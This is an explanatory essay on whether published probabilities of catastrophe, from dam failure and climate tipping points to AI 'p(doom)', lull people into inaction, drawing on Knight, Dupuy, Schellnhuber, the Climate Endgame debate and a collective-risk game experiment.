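# Do probability estimates of catastrophe create false reassurance?

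## What is a probability of catastrophe, and what is said against stating one?

A probability of catastrophe is the chance, expressed as a number, that a very large disaster will happen within some period. Engineers calculate such probabilities for reactors and rockets, climate scientists assign them to levels of warming, and some philosophers and AI researchers now offer them for the end of civilisation. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of a large disaster or worse, up to the end of civilisation. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

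A probability of catastrophe means little until its author says which event it covers. The cosmologist Martin Rees put the chance of a collapse of civilisation at one in two, while the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that humanity does not get through the next hundred years at one in six. Ord explained the difference to Lofthouse (2020), in *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, by saying that Rees had counted collapses from which people might recover, while he had counted only those from which they could not.

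People who study catastrophic risks disagree about whether publishing probability estimates does any good. Some think that any figure below 100 per cent lets people relax or gives them an excuse to put off acting. Others think that nobody can compare dangers without figures, and that vague words reassure people more than numbers do. Much of the disagreement depends on what kind of thing a probability of catastrophe is.

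### Counted frequencies and degrees of belief

People who read probability as frequency take it to mean the share of similar cases in which an event occurs. A one-in-six chance of rolling a one, for example, means that about 1,000 of 6,000 throws of a fair die will come up one. Insurers treat house fires this way. This reading works poorly for events that have never happened, for which the count is zero, and for events that happen only once. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) discusses this difficulty as the problem of the single case.

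The physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who founded the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, made this point in his foreword to *What Lies Beneath* (Spratt and Dunlop, 2017), a report on climate risk. He wrote that to get a true frequency for the results of global warming, scientists would have to rerun the Industrial Revolution about a thousand times, starting each time from the Earth as it was in 1750. He added that the conventional probability of the world's destruction would be zero because it has never happened, but that this holds only if conditions stay as they were.

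On the other main reading, a probability is a degree of belief, or how confident someone is. Philosophers have long defined this using bets. Your degree of belief in an event is the price, in pounds, at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks £100 is the fair price for a ticket paying £600 has a degree of belief of one in six. A winning bet on the end of the world would be hard to collect, so the usual solution is to ask only what price the person considers fair, whether or not they actually bet.

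A person's probabilities have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a woman gives 10 per cent to extinction by disease, 5 per cent to extinction by war and 12 per cent to extinction by one or the other, and suppose the two cannot both happen. She would then sell for £12 a ticket that pays £100 on either, and pay £15 for two separate £100 tickets, one on each. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so she is certain to lose £3. To avoid this loss, she must give 15 per cent to "one or the other". Consistency limits only how her numbers relate to each other, so she is almost free to choose the ones she starts with. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years at anywhere from one in 100 billion to one in 10, and each of them could have been consistent.

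Of these two readings, only degree of belief can give a probability above zero to something that has never happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other readings that can also apply to a single event. Some philosophers think a probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, regardless of anyone's confidence in it, and others think it is a physical tendency in the situation itself. Neither view provides a method for working out the probability that civilisation will end, so someone has to judge it, and the figure the public sees is that person's degree of belief.

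A weather forecaster's "one in six" chance of rain is a degree of belief about tomorrow, but anyone can check the forecaster by counting how often it rained on days that got that forecast. It should be about a sixth of them. This check doesn't work for forecasts of human extinction.

### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He reserved the word "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. A champagne maker cannot tell which of his bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them do, so he treats the loss as a fixed cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual for anyone to form such a group. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory. The manufacturer calculates what he can, makes an estimate and judges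 how far to trust it, but there are too few cases like his to tabulate.

Knight wrote that in a single isolated case, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. People express their opinion as a fraction and feel towards it as they would towards any other odds. But he added that an intelligent person hardly ever treats a case as wholly isolated, since similar choices will recur. The one exception he allowed was a decision that puts a person's whole fortune or life at stake. A catastrophe is that exception on the largest scale, because there is no later chance to recover the loss. Knight also thought it "fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a judgement is correct. Both supporters and critics of stating a probability of catastrophe can therefore cite him, because he held that people facing one-off dangers do act on fractions but go wrong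 if they mistake the fraction for a measurement.

### Expected loss and conditional probability

Two calculations connect a probability with a decision, and one example can illustrate both. Suppose a town of 6,000 people lies below an old dam. After an inspection, engineers estimate a one-in-six chance that the dam will fail this winter, which would kill everyone in the town. The engineers can draw on records of failures at other dams, but this dam has its own cracks and has held so far, so their estimate is a degree of belief.

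Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Here it is 6,000 divided by six, or 1,000 deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general form for a loss L that occurs only if an event E does:

$$E[L] = P(E) \times E[L \mid E]$$

The last term is the average loss when the event happens. If a failure of the dam were equally likely to kill 6,000 people or 2,000, the average would be 4,000 and the expected loss about 667. The name "expected loss" can mislead, since nobody in the original case expects 1,000 deaths; there will be either none or 6,000. The formula also doesn't specify how bad it would be to lose everything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the formula assigns no agreed value to humanity's future, so whoever uses it has to supply one. If that value is enormous, so is the expected loss, which is why the philosopher Hilary Greaves,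 in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it plausible that even a tiny cut in the probability of such an event could matter a great deal.

The dam also shows that a risk well below 100 per cent can be intolerable. It has a five in six chance of holding, but no sensible person would sleep under it. Rees noted that one in six is the chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette, and in the passage that Lofthouse quotes he called the game a "blazingly foolish" gamble for anyone who does not place a very low value on life. Saying that a one-in-six catastrophe "probably won't happen" is accurate, but it is a poor guide to what to do.

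A conditional probability is the probability of an event given a stated condition. It equals the probability that the event and the condition both occur, divided by the probability of the condition. A die lands on one with probability 1/6 and on an odd number with probability 3/6, so the probability of a one, given that the number is odd, is 1/3.

Now suppose the town council can lower the water behind the dam. The engineers think the chance of failure is 3/10 if the council leaves the reservoir full and 1/30 if it lowers the water. They regard the council as equally likely to do either, so their overall figure is the average of the two, 1/6. The expected loss is 1,800 deaths with a full reservoir and 200 with a lowered one. Those two figures are more useful to the council than the overall expected loss of 1,000.

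### False reassurance

A statement about a risk creates false reassurance when it leads people to do less than the evidence warrants, however they feel. Suppose the evidence warrants leaving home for the winter. A family that hears the risk is "one in six" and calmly drives to a cousin's house is not falsely reassured, but a family that stays home because of that estimate is, even if they feel dreadful.

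Doing less because a risk really is small is not false reassurance. If good evidence put the chance of another dam failing at one in ten million, the people below it could ignore the risk. Ord similarly argues that humanity has lived with asteroids and supervolcanoes for some 200,000 years, which suggests that they are not worth worrying much about. Lofthouse remarks that this could comfort the "preppers" who have rearranged their lives around one such danger. A prepper who sold his bunker after reading Ord's argument would be properly reassured.

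The test is hard to apply because it requires a view of what the evidence warrants, and experts whose estimates differ ten-billion-fold disagree about that. It also requires some reason to think that the statement caused the inaction. Ord told Lofthouse in the spring of 2020 that people had understood the risk of a pandemic well but had not changed their behaviour to match. Probability estimates may play no part in neglect of that sort.

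### Four claims against the number

The charge that probabilities reassure falsely covers four separate claims, and it is quite possible to accept one of them and reject the rest.

The simplest objection is that the published number is too low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that scientific calculations often put comfortingly low probabilities on disasters such as asteroid impacts, and that a calculated figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If the dam's engineers had overlooked a crack and reported one in 6,000, the townspeople could have drowned even though they read the report correctly and acted on it sensibly. This objection applies to bad estimates, and the remedy is a better estimate or an allowance for error, either of which may still be a number.

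Another objection is that even when the figure is sound, people round it down, treating a one-in-six chance of catastrophe as if it were zero. Spratt and Dunlop come close to this when they protest that climate policy has normalised a one-in-two or one-in-three chance of missing a goal. Their example does not quite establish that people round down, because a government may understand a one-in-three chance and still decide to accept it, which is a fault of judgement or morals rather than arithmetic. Testing the objection would require giving people figures and observing what they do.

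Stating a probability can also lead people to delay action. A council that receives an estimate of a dam's risk of failure may consider it unfinished if the margin of error is wide, and commission another survey. A short delay may be sensible if the survey could change the decision, but it becomes false reassurance if the dam could fail before the survey is finished. Spratt and Dunlop say of climate change that by the time perfect information arrives it will be too late to act. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly argues that nobody can really estimate the probability that synthetic biology will kill everyone, and that this is no reason to skip precautions against it.

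The last claim is that a single figure conceals how far the outcome depends on what people do. A resident who hears "one in six" may think of the dam as a fair die, whose odds nobody can change. But the chance is three in ten if the council leaves the reservoir full and one in thirty if it lowers the water. Critics of "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, often make this objection. A further problem arises when the people who read the number can also act. The engineers reached one in six by assuming an even chance that the council would lower the water. If the councillors find that figure bearable and so leave the reservoir full, the right figure becomes three in ten. Publishing both conditional probabilities would deal with most of this.

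One objection to all four claims is that nobody can rank risks without numbers. Suppose the town also has a chemical works, with one chance in fifty of an accident this winter that would kill the same 6,000 people, and money to deal with only one of the two dangers. An inspector who writes "significant risk" about both gives the council no help in choosing, whereas the expected losses, 1,000 deaths from the first danger and 120 from the chemical works, show where to spend the money. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives probabilities instead of writing "significant risk", on the ground that figures convey a best guess and help people disagree productively. Figures also make changes of mind visible. A note added to the paper in May 2022 reports that the estimates had shifted and puts the overall probability of catastrophe by 2070 above 10 per cent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023)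 answers the complaint that such numbers are rough by saying that risk managers commonly work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and have no alternative when "doing nothing" is itself one of the options. Even *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that governments must prioritise, and notes that they do not worry much about alien invasions. Anyone who rejects the figures still needs to offer governments another way to distinguish the risk from AI from the risk of alien invasion.

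## Why might a figure below 100 per cent weaken the will to act?

In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a 2005 talk at Stanford University, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argued that people can know a catastrophe is coming and still not believe it. In his account, they picture the future as a tree in which some branches lead to the disaster and others avoid it, and while a safe branch remains they see nothing real to fear. If he is right, even a probability of 90 per cent may weaken the will to act, because it leaves a 10 per cent chance of avoiding the disaster.

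Hans Joachim Schellnhuber's complaint is narrower: climate scientists are so attached to calculating probabilities that they neglect the outcomes that matter most, for which no calculation makes sense. As a remedy, Dupuy wants people to think of the catastrophe as fated, while Schellnhuber wants scientists to work out what could happen, however unlikely it seems.

### Knowing without believing

Dupuy's best example comes from the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled how he had felt about a war between France and Germany before 1914. War had seemed to him both probable and impossible, and he held this contradictory idea until the day Germany declared it. He was then struck by how little fuss there had been as war went from an abstract idea to a fact. Bergson had been unable to believe that war would happen even though he had not underestimated the odds.

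Dupuy says governments behave in much the same way. Before anyone talked of precaution, they acted only after disasters had occurred. He also cites an English researcher's "inverse principle of risk evaluation", which holds that communities recognise a danger only to the extent that they think solutions exist. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy adds a case from Primo Levi, who asked why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the railway platform at Auschwitz. Levi quoted an old German saying that what is not morally possible cannot exist.

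In these cases, people disbelieved what they had good reason to expect. The cases don't show that picturing the future as branching caused their disbelief, and the English researcher's principle suggests a different cause. Dupuy himself says that people reject the prospect of environmental catastrophe because accepting it would force them to question what they have learned to call progress. Someone who rejects it for that reason would presumably do so even if the figure were 100 per cent.

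### Dupuy's case against degrees of belief

Most published probabilities of catastrophe are degrees of belief, and Dupuy objects to these in particular. In the 1950s Leonard Savage, an American statistician, showed how a person can attach a probability to any event at all, provided that her choices are consistent. Economists then largely gave up Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. On Savage's approach, someone who does not know a probability assigns weights to the values it might have and averages them. Suppose a woman faces an urn of black and white balls and thinks it equally likely that one third or two thirds of them are black. Her probability of drawing a black ball is

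$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which is the same as her probability of heads on a fair coin. Dupuy complains that this puts ignorance on the same level as real chance, as if more research could always remove the ignorance.

He gives three reasons why research cannot remove the uncertainty. First, ecosystems absorb damage up to some threshold and then change abruptly, so warning signs appear only when it is too late. A cost-benefit analysis finds almost no cost in doing harm far from the threshold, while close to it the only sensible policy is to stop, whatever that takes. Second, small early accidents in a new technology can grow through feedback until they set the course of a whole industry, and nobody can foresee which accidents will matter. Third, as a matter of logic, a public forecast of the date of a financial crash defeats itself.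 If people learned when a bubble would burst, they would sell at once and it would burst sooner.

The first two reasons show that estimates of catastrophe will often be poor, but not that people can do without them. Dupuy concedes that humans are just as unable to foresee the fall of a die, because only an infinite calculator could predict it, yet everyone puts the chance of a six at one in six. He replies that a catastrophe, unlike a throw of a die, is a singular event. But degrees of belief apply to singular events as well. The point about bubbles is harder to answer. The engineers at the dam had the same problem, because the right figure depended on what the council did after reading it.

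### His case against the precautionary principle

Dupuy thinks the precautionary principle rests on a mistake about why people fail to act. The version he quotes says that a lack of scientific certainty must not delay effective and proportionate measures against grave, irreversible damage to the environment.

Dupuy first objects to the wording of the precautionary principle, since nobody can say what response would be proportionate to damage of unknown size. The principle also applies only when people know that they are uncertain, and sometimes they don't. Dupuy compares this to the eye's blind spot, where we don't notice that we are not seeing. A call for precaution also usually comes with a call for more research, which may turn up complications that leave a government less sure than before.

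Dupuy also draws on what philosophers call moral luck, the idea that how well someone acted can depend partly on how things turned out. A person who bets on black when two thirds of the balls in an urn are black has bet well, even if a white ball comes out. But when a drunk driver brakes late at a red light and skids over the pedestrian crossing, the law and most people judge him far more harshly if a child was there than if the crossing was empty. Dupuy believes that later generations will judge humanity's technological choices as people judge the driver, and that calculating the odds leaves this out.

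He may be right about how people judge, but the driver needs advice before he starts the car. He cannot yet know whether a child will be there, so he can weigh only the danger of driving drunk.

Dupuy mainly objects that advocates of precaution treat uncertainty as the obstacle to action, when he considers it "at most an alibi". He cites forecasts of warming by 2100, which then ranged from two to six degrees Celsius. About half of that range came from uncertainty about how far people would cut their emissions. He says it would be absurd for people to delay acting because they do not know how they will act.

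### The catastrophe as fate

Dupuy starts from the work of the German philosopher Hans Jonas, author of *The Imperative of Responsibility*. Jonas held that we have a duty to foresee the consequences of modern technology because it is so powerful, but that it is too complicated for us to do so. He also believed that an ethics for this situation would need a new metaphysics. Dupuy agrees, and thinks this metaphysics must replace our idea of time.

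He illustrates the change with a parable by Günther Anders, a friend of Jonas. Noah is tired of predicting a flood that nobody takes seriously. One day he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only the bereaved may wear, and a crowd gathers to ask who has died. He answers that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false". Talk of a possible flood had bored Noah's neighbours, but they began to work once he mourned it as if it had already happened.

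Dupuy calls the usual picture of time, in which the future branches, "occurring time". His alternative, "projected time", is a loop in which the future is as fixed as the past. People foresee a future, react to it and thereby bring it about. A forecast fits into this loop only if it still comes true after people have heard it and reacted. Suppose planners announce that the economy will grow by 5 per cent, and firms that expect 5 per cent invest exactly enough to produce it. The forecast is then a fixed point. If f(x) is the growth that follows an announcement of x, planners need a value for which f(x) = x. Dupuy's real-world example is French economic planning as Pierre Massé conceived it, in which officials looked for a picture of the future attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to act on.

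A catastrophe cannot be a fixed point of this kind, because if a prophet announces one and people believe him, they prevent it and prove him wrong. If he announces that all will be well, they may grow careless and cause it, which also proves him wrong. Dupuy, in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who similarly wrote that anyone certain of war helps to bring it on, and that anyone certain of peace behaves carelessly and drifts into war.

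Near the end of the 2005 talk, Dupuy proposes a solution: people should fix on an image of the future that is repulsive and credible enough to make them block it, "barring an accident". He writes ε for the very small probability of that accident. Deterrence then works with probability 1 − ε, and he claims it works because it may fail with probability ε. If ε were zero, the future would contain no catastrophe, so nothing would frighten people into continued effort. By analogy with quantum physics, in which a system can be in two states at once, he says that the fixed future contains both the catastrophe and its absence.

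Dupuy applies this idea mainly to nuclear deterrence, as Timothy Bryar explains in *MAD Thinking*, a review of two of Dupuy's books. A threat to retaliate with nuclear weapons is hard to believe, because a leader whose country has already been destroyed gains nothing by carrying it out. And if deterrence worked perfectly, nothing would remind people of what it was preventing. Dupuy thinks the dozens of near misses during and after the Cold War provided that reminder. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the 1960s, concluded from them that the world had been lucky, but Dupuy wonders whether the near misses protected people from complacency.

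The absence of nuclear war since 1945 cannot settle whether the reason was luck, as McNamara thought, or fate, as Dupuy argues, because it is consistent with both. It is also consistent with a third explanation, that leaders thought there was some chance of annihilation and found even a modest chance intolerable. This explanation requires only the ordinary view of time, in which the future can branch.

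### How literally should anyone take this?

*Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), a philosophy paper that compares Dupuy with Gilles Deleuze, reports that he asks only that a metaphysics, such as one in which the future is fixed, be consistent and useful. He compares choosing one to a physicist adopting a non-Euclidean geometry because it is convenient.

The same paper sets out a simplified version of projected time and then the full one. In the simple version, the catastrophe will certainly come but has no date, and each generation's efforts push it further off. Dupuy rejects this version because it makes the catastrophe both fated and avoidable, and because it might persuade people that trying is pointless. In the full version, someone says today that the catastrophe will necessarily have happened by a certain later moment. The statement is true when she makes it. If that moment arrives and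 nothing has happened, the statement becomes false from then on, which is not a contradiction because its truth is judged separately at each time.

Dupuy's metaphysics is ingenious, but if it need only be useful, its value depends on whether it moves people, and the paper gives reasons to doubt that it would. Dupuy says that people must coordinate around a shared image of the future, but companies and politicians who profit from fossil fuels have little reason to join in, and some of the very rich already plan to sit out the collapse in bunkers. Anyone who notices this may feel more helpless than before. The paper also cites Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar who has written on Dupuy's philosophy, who thinks that people who see how hard enlightened doomsaying would be to carry out might just hope for good luck. Dupuy admits that enlightened doomsaying is not a blueprint for political action.

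A further difficulty is that Dupuy, who began by objecting to estimates that leave people a safe future, ends with a future in which the catastrophe is a very unlikely accident. By 2020 he was saying that no probability can apply here, because probabilities deal in alternatives (the catastrophe happens or it doesn't), whereas his fixed future includes both. But he also said that the catastrophe should have as little "weight" in that future as possible, and an infinitesimal weight in the case of a world nuclear war. It is hard to see why "infinitesimal" should alarm a citizen more than "one in six".

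### What certainty costs

In the passage that Dupuy quotes, Jonas defended prophets of doom against mockery when the disaster they predicted never comes. He wrote that such a prophecy "is made to avert its coming" and that to have been wrong may be the alarmists' merit. Jonas has a point, because a disaster that people prevent goes on looking impossible, and the effort spent on preventing it then looks like a waste.

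But anyone who raises a false alarm can offer the same defence. If someone announces a catastrophe and it fails to arrive, either people heeded the warning or the warning was mistaken, and an unconditional prophecy gives no way to tell which. A conditional forecast is easier to check. The French traffic service Bison futé, for example, forecasts how congested the roads will be if nobody changes plans. If the roads stay clear, one can check whether drivers left earlier or took another route. Dupuy sees no logical problem in such warnings, but he thinks they lack the force of prophecy because they describe a future that need not happen.

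Certainty can also persuade people to give up. Dupuy severely criticises the French "collapsologists", who predict the end of industrial civilisation, though they might seem to be his allies. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, declared in 2019 that collapse was certain around 2030, give or take a few years, and that people could now change the path to it only slightly. Dupuy thinks such announcements discourage people from acting and so make collapse more likely, just as blithe optimism does. Giving a date also puts the speaker's credibility at risk. If industrial society is still running in the late 2030s, anyone who remembers Cochet's forecast will have a reason to discount the next one.

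Some collapsologists credit Dupuy with the idea that people are most likely to avoid a catastrophe if they believe it is certain. He calls this idea absurd and accuses them of confusing the certain with the necessary. An event is necessary if it cannot fail to happen, and certain if someone is sure of it. For instance, the top card of a shuffled pack is already settled, although nobody can be certain which card it is. Dupuy wants people to regard the future as settled but stay unsure what it contains. He makes an elaborate case against probabilities, but he does not recommend replacing them with 100 per cent.

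### Schellnhuber's "Probability Obsession"

In his foreword to the report by Spratt and Dunlop, Schellnhuber wrote that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, suffers from a "Probability Obsession". Researchers cannot rerun the Earth's history to count how often something happens, but he sees them return to counting whenever they ask, say, how often an ocean current collapsed under comparable conditions in the past. He calls such questions valuable but worries that no past period is really comparable, since greenhouse gases now stand at a level that humans have never experienced and almost eight billion people depend on the climate.

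A focus on probabilities favours familiar outcomes, because researchers can say most about outcomes for which they have good records, and those are rarely the worst ones. Schellnhuber thinks that calculating probabilities makes little sense in the most critical cases, such as the release of methane from thawing permafrost or the failure of entire states. He thinks scientists should look instead for possibilities, by which he means developments that are consistent with the present state of the planet and the processes they understand. He compares this to scenario planning, in which companies study an unlikely event because it would ruin them.

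He adds that the scientific profession rewards people for attacking new ideas. When a researcher proposes something unfamiliar, critics call it "speculative" and win applause. This would also keep the worst outcomes out of the reports, for reasons unrelated to probability.

The proposal works well for deciding what to study, since researchers can ask what would happen if a large store of methane escaped without estimating how likely that is. It works less well for deciding what to do, because the laws of physics allow a great many outcomes and a government cannot prepare equally for all of them. His argument also counts only against probabilities defined as frequencies, and a climate scientist can still hold a degree of belief about what will happen to a single planet.

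Spratt and Dunlop themselves use such figures when they want to alarm readers. They quote the climatologist Michael Mann, whose warning about a doubling of greenhouse gas concentrations depends on probabilities. Models give average warming of about 3°C in that case, with a standard deviation of 1.5°C. If the possible outcomes followed a bell curve, the chance of exceeding 6°C would be about 2 per cent. But the distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that extreme results are more likely than a bell curve would suggest, and Mann puts the chance nearer to 10 per cent.

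### The odds in a carbon budget

A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide or other greenhouse gases that people can still emit while keeping warming below a given limit. Because scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions, every budget carries some chance of passing that limit. A larger budget means a greater chance, so anyone who quotes a single budget has chosen, perhaps without noticing, how large a chance to accept.

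In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC estimated that the world could emit 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. The figure was 400 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance and 300 billion for a five-in-six chance. Emissions of around 40 billion tonnes a year have since used up more than half of the 500 billion tonnes and nearly all of the 300 billion.

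Spratt and Dunlop, who object to odds of this kind, draw a good comparison with other risks. Governments accept a level of climate risk that few people would accept in a bridge. In IPCC reports, "unlikely" describes an outcome outside the central two thirds of the range. Researchers whom Spratt and Dunlop quote point out that a 33 per cent chance would count as very high in many other kinds of risk assessment, where 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent would be a more typical threshold.

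They also say that no carbon budget is left if the chance of exceeding 2°C is to be no more than one in ten. That is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's 2021 assessment, which gave a remaining budget of 900 billion tonnes for a five-in-six chance of staying within that limit. Part of the gap may come from their belief that warming is underestimated by the usual estimates, which leave out slow feedbacks such as thawing permafrost.

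But Spratt and Dunlop's own account suggests that false reassurance may come from omitting the odds rather than stating them. They complain that discussions of carbon budgets are often opaque and too often fail to spell out the risk of failure. A minister who hears only that the country is "within the budget for 2°C" doesn't know that the budget carries a one-in-three chance of missing the goal, and she may well be falsely reassured. If she knew the odds, she could ask for the budget with a one-in-ten chance of missing it, and her critics could ask why she hadn't.

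### The quarrel over "Climate Endgame"

Schellnhuber and ten other researchers put his programme into practice in *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which called for systematic study of how climate change might lead to societal collapse or even human extinction. They noted that IPCC reports give less space to warming of 3°C or more than its likelihood deserves, partly because governments have set targets of 1.5°C and 2°C and partly because scientists fear being called alarmist. They wanted the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change.

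Kemp and colleagues place climate damage under "deep uncertainty", where people know neither the probabilities of the outcomes nor the full chain of causes that would produce them. Like Schellnhuber, they take this as a reason to look harder at the worst cases. They still use probabilities, citing as grounds for concern the IPCC's estimate of an 18 per cent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5°C. In the Potsdam Institute's *Considering catastrophe* (2022), a statement published with the paper, Johan Rockström, the institute's director and a co-author of the paper, spoke of the need to "do the math of disaster, in order to avoid it".

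Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study the worst cases but denied that scientists neglect them. The most extreme emissions scenarios, which many experts now consider implausible, account for about half of scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on the effects of warming. *Climate Endgame* itself used a scenario with no climate policy and heavy coal use in 2100 to project that two billion people would live in extremely hot places by 2070, compared with 30 million today. In the high scenario that Burgess and colleagues find more plausible, warming reaches between 2.1°C and 3.5°C by 2100, and the projected damage is about 2 to 15 per cent of world economic output.

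Burgess and colleagues also listed harms caused by past alarms. Fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, based on forecasts that proved wrong, contributed to programmes of forced sterilisation and abortion in several countries. They attribute up to 100 million coerced abortions to China's one-child policy. In 2021 the government of Sri Lanka, worried about pollution, suddenly banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, which helped cause an agricultural and economic crisis. Burgess and colleagues suspect that talk of climate catastrophe is also harming young people. In one international survey, 45 per cent of young people said that thoughts of climate change made their daily lives worse. That survey cannot show whether the cause was exaggerated talk or the warming itself, but the population programmes are a serious warning about what governments may do when they feel sure of disaster.

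The reply began with a point about counting. A high-emissions scenario, wrote Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, is not the same thing as a catastrophe. The planet might respond more strongly than expected to modest emissions, or fragile societies might break down at a modest level of warming. They named five layers at which things could go wrong: emissions, the response of the Earth, the impacts on people, the fragility of societies and the way people react. Suppose each layer has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and the layers are independent. The chance that at least one fails is

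$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 0.049,$$

or about 5 per cent.

This example shows well how small risks add up, but its 99 per cent figure is an assumption. Kemp and colleagues remark that the layers are not independent. Even so, if each layer has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the total risk cannot exceed 5 per cent. It is lower when failures tend to happen together, and falls to 1 per cent if all five layers always fail at once. Dependence can push the total above 5 per cent only if trouble in one layer raises the chance of failure in another above 1 per cent.

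Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), a second group of critics, feared in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game* that a programme of studying catastrophe would make climate change look inevitable and lead to inaction. They preferred to help communities of between 10,000 and a million people find their own ways to cut emissions and adapt. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) replied in *Reply to Bhowmik et al* that this fear rests on a misunderstanding: "Risk is probabilistic", and people can change both the chance of a disaster and the damage it would do. They also said there was no strong evidence that discussing extreme risks causes fatalism, and that experiments on alarming messages have had mixed results.

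Schellnhuber co-wrote this reply, which argues that catastrophe is a matter of probability, so nobody should despair. Four years earlier, he had mocked the IPCC's obsession with probability. The two positions need not conflict, since he had objected to calculated frequencies and the reply doesn't use them. But the reply does reverse Dupuy's argument. Dupuy feared that people relax because the future has more than one possible outcome, while Kemp and colleagues think this is what gives people a reason to act.

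### Which catastrophe should count as certain?

If Dupuy is right that people take a danger seriously only when they treat it as bound to happen, they still need to know which danger to treat this way. A US policy shows how hard that choice is. After the attacks of September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly told officials that if there was a one per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty. The journalist Ron Suskind called this the "one per cent doctrine" in his 2006 book of the same name.

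Unlike Dupuy, Cheney was talking about how a government should respond, whatever its officials believed. But his doctrine shows what happens when one rounds a small chance up to 100 per cent. A danger with a one per cent chance calls for the same response as one with a 50 per cent chance, so the government can no longer put the more likely one first. The response also has its own risks. If a war to stop the weapon had a one per cent chance of starting a nuclear exchange, officials who applied the doctrine consistently would have to treat that exchange as certain too, and would be obliged both to fight the war and to avoid it.

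Climate policy contains a real choice of this sort. Kemp and colleagues discuss a proposal to spray aerosols into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The most likely result might be better than unchecked warming. But if a war or an economic collapse interrupted the spraying, the planet would heat up abruptly, which could be worse than the warming the aerosols had held off. Someone who is certain of catastrophic warming will want to spray, while someone who is certain of an interruption will refuse. To decide, a government has to consider how likely each disaster is and how bad it would be.

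The climatologist Stefan Rahmstorf warns of catastrophe without claiming that it is certain. He told Spratt and Dunlop that for more than twenty years he had put the risk of the Atlantic's main system of currents collapsing this century at perhaps 5 per cent, and had argued that this was far too great a risk to take. He said nobody would board an aircraft with a 5 per cent chance of crashing.

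## Do people do less when a disaster is presented as a chance?

Dupuy's evidence that people relax while they can still see a way out came mostly from memoirs and parables. Economists and psychologists have tested similar claims by giving people money, telling them how likely they are to lose it and recording what they spend to protect it. People in these experiments often spend less on protection when they are told a loss is less likely. This counts as false reassurance only if a sensible person would have spent more at the same odds.

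### A shared target and three levels of risk

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which students played in groups of six, each starting with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a shared "climate account". If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept their remaining money, and the €120 paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it held less, they faced a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing all their remaining money. Players knew the odds from the start and could not talk to each other. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

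| Chance of losing everything after failure | Groups that reached €120 | Average total paid in | Kept by a player who pays €20 in a group that succeeds | Expected by a player who pays nothing in a group that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €118 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €92 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €73 | €20 | €36 |

Groups did worse as the danger became less likely, which seems to support Dupuy, but the last two columns show that players had a good reason to behave this way. A player who pays a fair share of the target, €20, has €20 left. If the chance of disaster is p, a player who pays nothing in a group that fails can expect to keep 40 × (1 − p) euros. This is less than €20 only if p is above 50 per cent, so 50 per cent is the break-even probability, above which a precaution is worth its cost.

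At 10 per cent, it made sense to pay nothing, because six players who did so could expect to keep €216 between them, while six who paid their fair shares would keep €120. Even a group able to sign a binding contract would have made more money on average by agreeing to miss the target. So the failure of all ten groups at this level does not show that "10 per cent" falsely reassured anyone. The players still paid in about €12 each, which gave them no protection because their groups missed the target.

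At 90 per cent, half of the groups failed, so players did less than the odds warranted. A group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €24, which gave every group a strong reason to reach the target. But one player cannot reach €120 alone, and any money she puts in is wasted if the other five pay nothing. Someone who expects the others to hold back therefore has a reason to hold back too, however high the risk. Milinski and colleagues note that the groups that failed at 90 per cent missed the target only narrowly, which suggests that most players took the danger seriously and that some hoped the others would cover the last few euros.

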